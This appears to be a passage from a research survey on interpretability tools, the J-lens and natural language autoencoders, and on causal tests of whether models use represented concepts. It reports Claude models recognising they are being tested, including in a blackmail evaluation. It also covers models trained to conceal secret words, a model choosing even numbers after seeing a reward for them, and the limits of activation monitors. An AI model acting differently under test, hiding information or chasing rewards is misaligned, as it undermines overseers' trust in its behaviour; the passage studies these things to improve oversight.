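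People can't check claims about what a model represents about its own situation by reading a text, as they can with claims about the text itself. In one such case, the researchers looked for indirect signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted a transcript as showing this recognition if any description mentioned a test.

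This method flagged 4% of real programming sessions. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model had never mentioned a test in its text. Rewriting the test prompts to be more realistic lowered the share flagged or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where the researchers tried it. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions revealed less awareness of being tested than the model's own text did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long transcript. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every state is impractical.

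*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the common objection that a verbaliser merely reconstructs the nearby text and comments on that. It used 12 models, each trained to conceal one of three words. The prompts asking for the secret contained none of the words, but the descriptions named the right one at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalisers had been trained on the original models, not on the copies with secrets. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that verbalisers work on lightly retrained copies with little loss, so an overseer wouldn't need a new one for every version.

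### Readable but unused

Anthropic's J-lens is an improved form of vocabulary projection. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimate how a small change to a hidden state at layer *ℓ* would alter the last layer's states at the same and later positions. Averaged over 1,000 texts, this gives a matrix *J*, which converts the state into the last layer's format before the usual projection:

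scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

Here norm is the model's final normalization step. The J-lens gives readable results in earlier layers than ordinary projection does. For instance, when Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the list in that order from earlier to later layers.

Gurnee and colleagues also used it to show that a concept can be readable without affecting the output. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the part of its hidden states that represented "Spanish" with the part for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the name of the language was about equally readable in both kinds of task, so a monitor that detected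 "Spanish" could not have shown when the model was using it.

A blank J-lens result doesn't prove that a model lacks a piece of information, or even that it isn't using it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text, it could break lines at about the right width, yet the J-lens showed no number for the line length. The number became readable when the model had to state the length.

### Testing whether a step was used

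Reading a value from a hidden state is the weakest kind of evidence that the model uses that value. Dilgren and Wiegreffe got stronger evidence by changing the questions, which showed that the number in a thought depends on the question in the expected way. To show that the answer also depends on the thought, which changing the questions doesn't do, researchers have to edit the hidden state and predict what the model will do next.

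Gurnee and colleagues tested prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider", which the model never writes. When they replaced the part of the hidden state for "spider" with the part for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, with replacements drawn at random from the same category, the model's top answer matched the one implied by the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

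The edit might have worked only because the vector for "spider" already contained some trace of "8". To check, the researchers also replaced the answers directly. Replacing the intermediate concept took effect earlier than replacing the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model apparently used the concept before it had worked out the answer.

Edits to a verbaliser's descriptions give similar but weaker evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a model's state partway through a rhyme. Moving the state in the direction of that change altered the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another test, the model had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed a reward for even numbers, and it usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced odd answers more often than moving the state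 in a random direction did. This is better evidence than the rhyme test because the edit didn't contain the output it produced.

None of the three experiments on latent models includes such an edit. If the model used the 24 inside a thought, changing it to 20 should turn Natalia's 72 into 68. The test also needs two controls that should leave the answer at 72: an equally large change in an unrelated direction, and the change from 24 to 20 made after the model has done the addition.

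If the answer stayed at 72 throughout, the model might still have been using the thought. It can recompute the 24 in later thoughts by attending to the question, so the researchers would also have to hold the edited value fixed at every later step. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar indirect route in ordinary models. When they edited only the part of a concept's representation that lies outside the J-lens vectors, the answer still changed in 28% of trials. When they also held the J-lens part at its original value, the figure fell to 6%.
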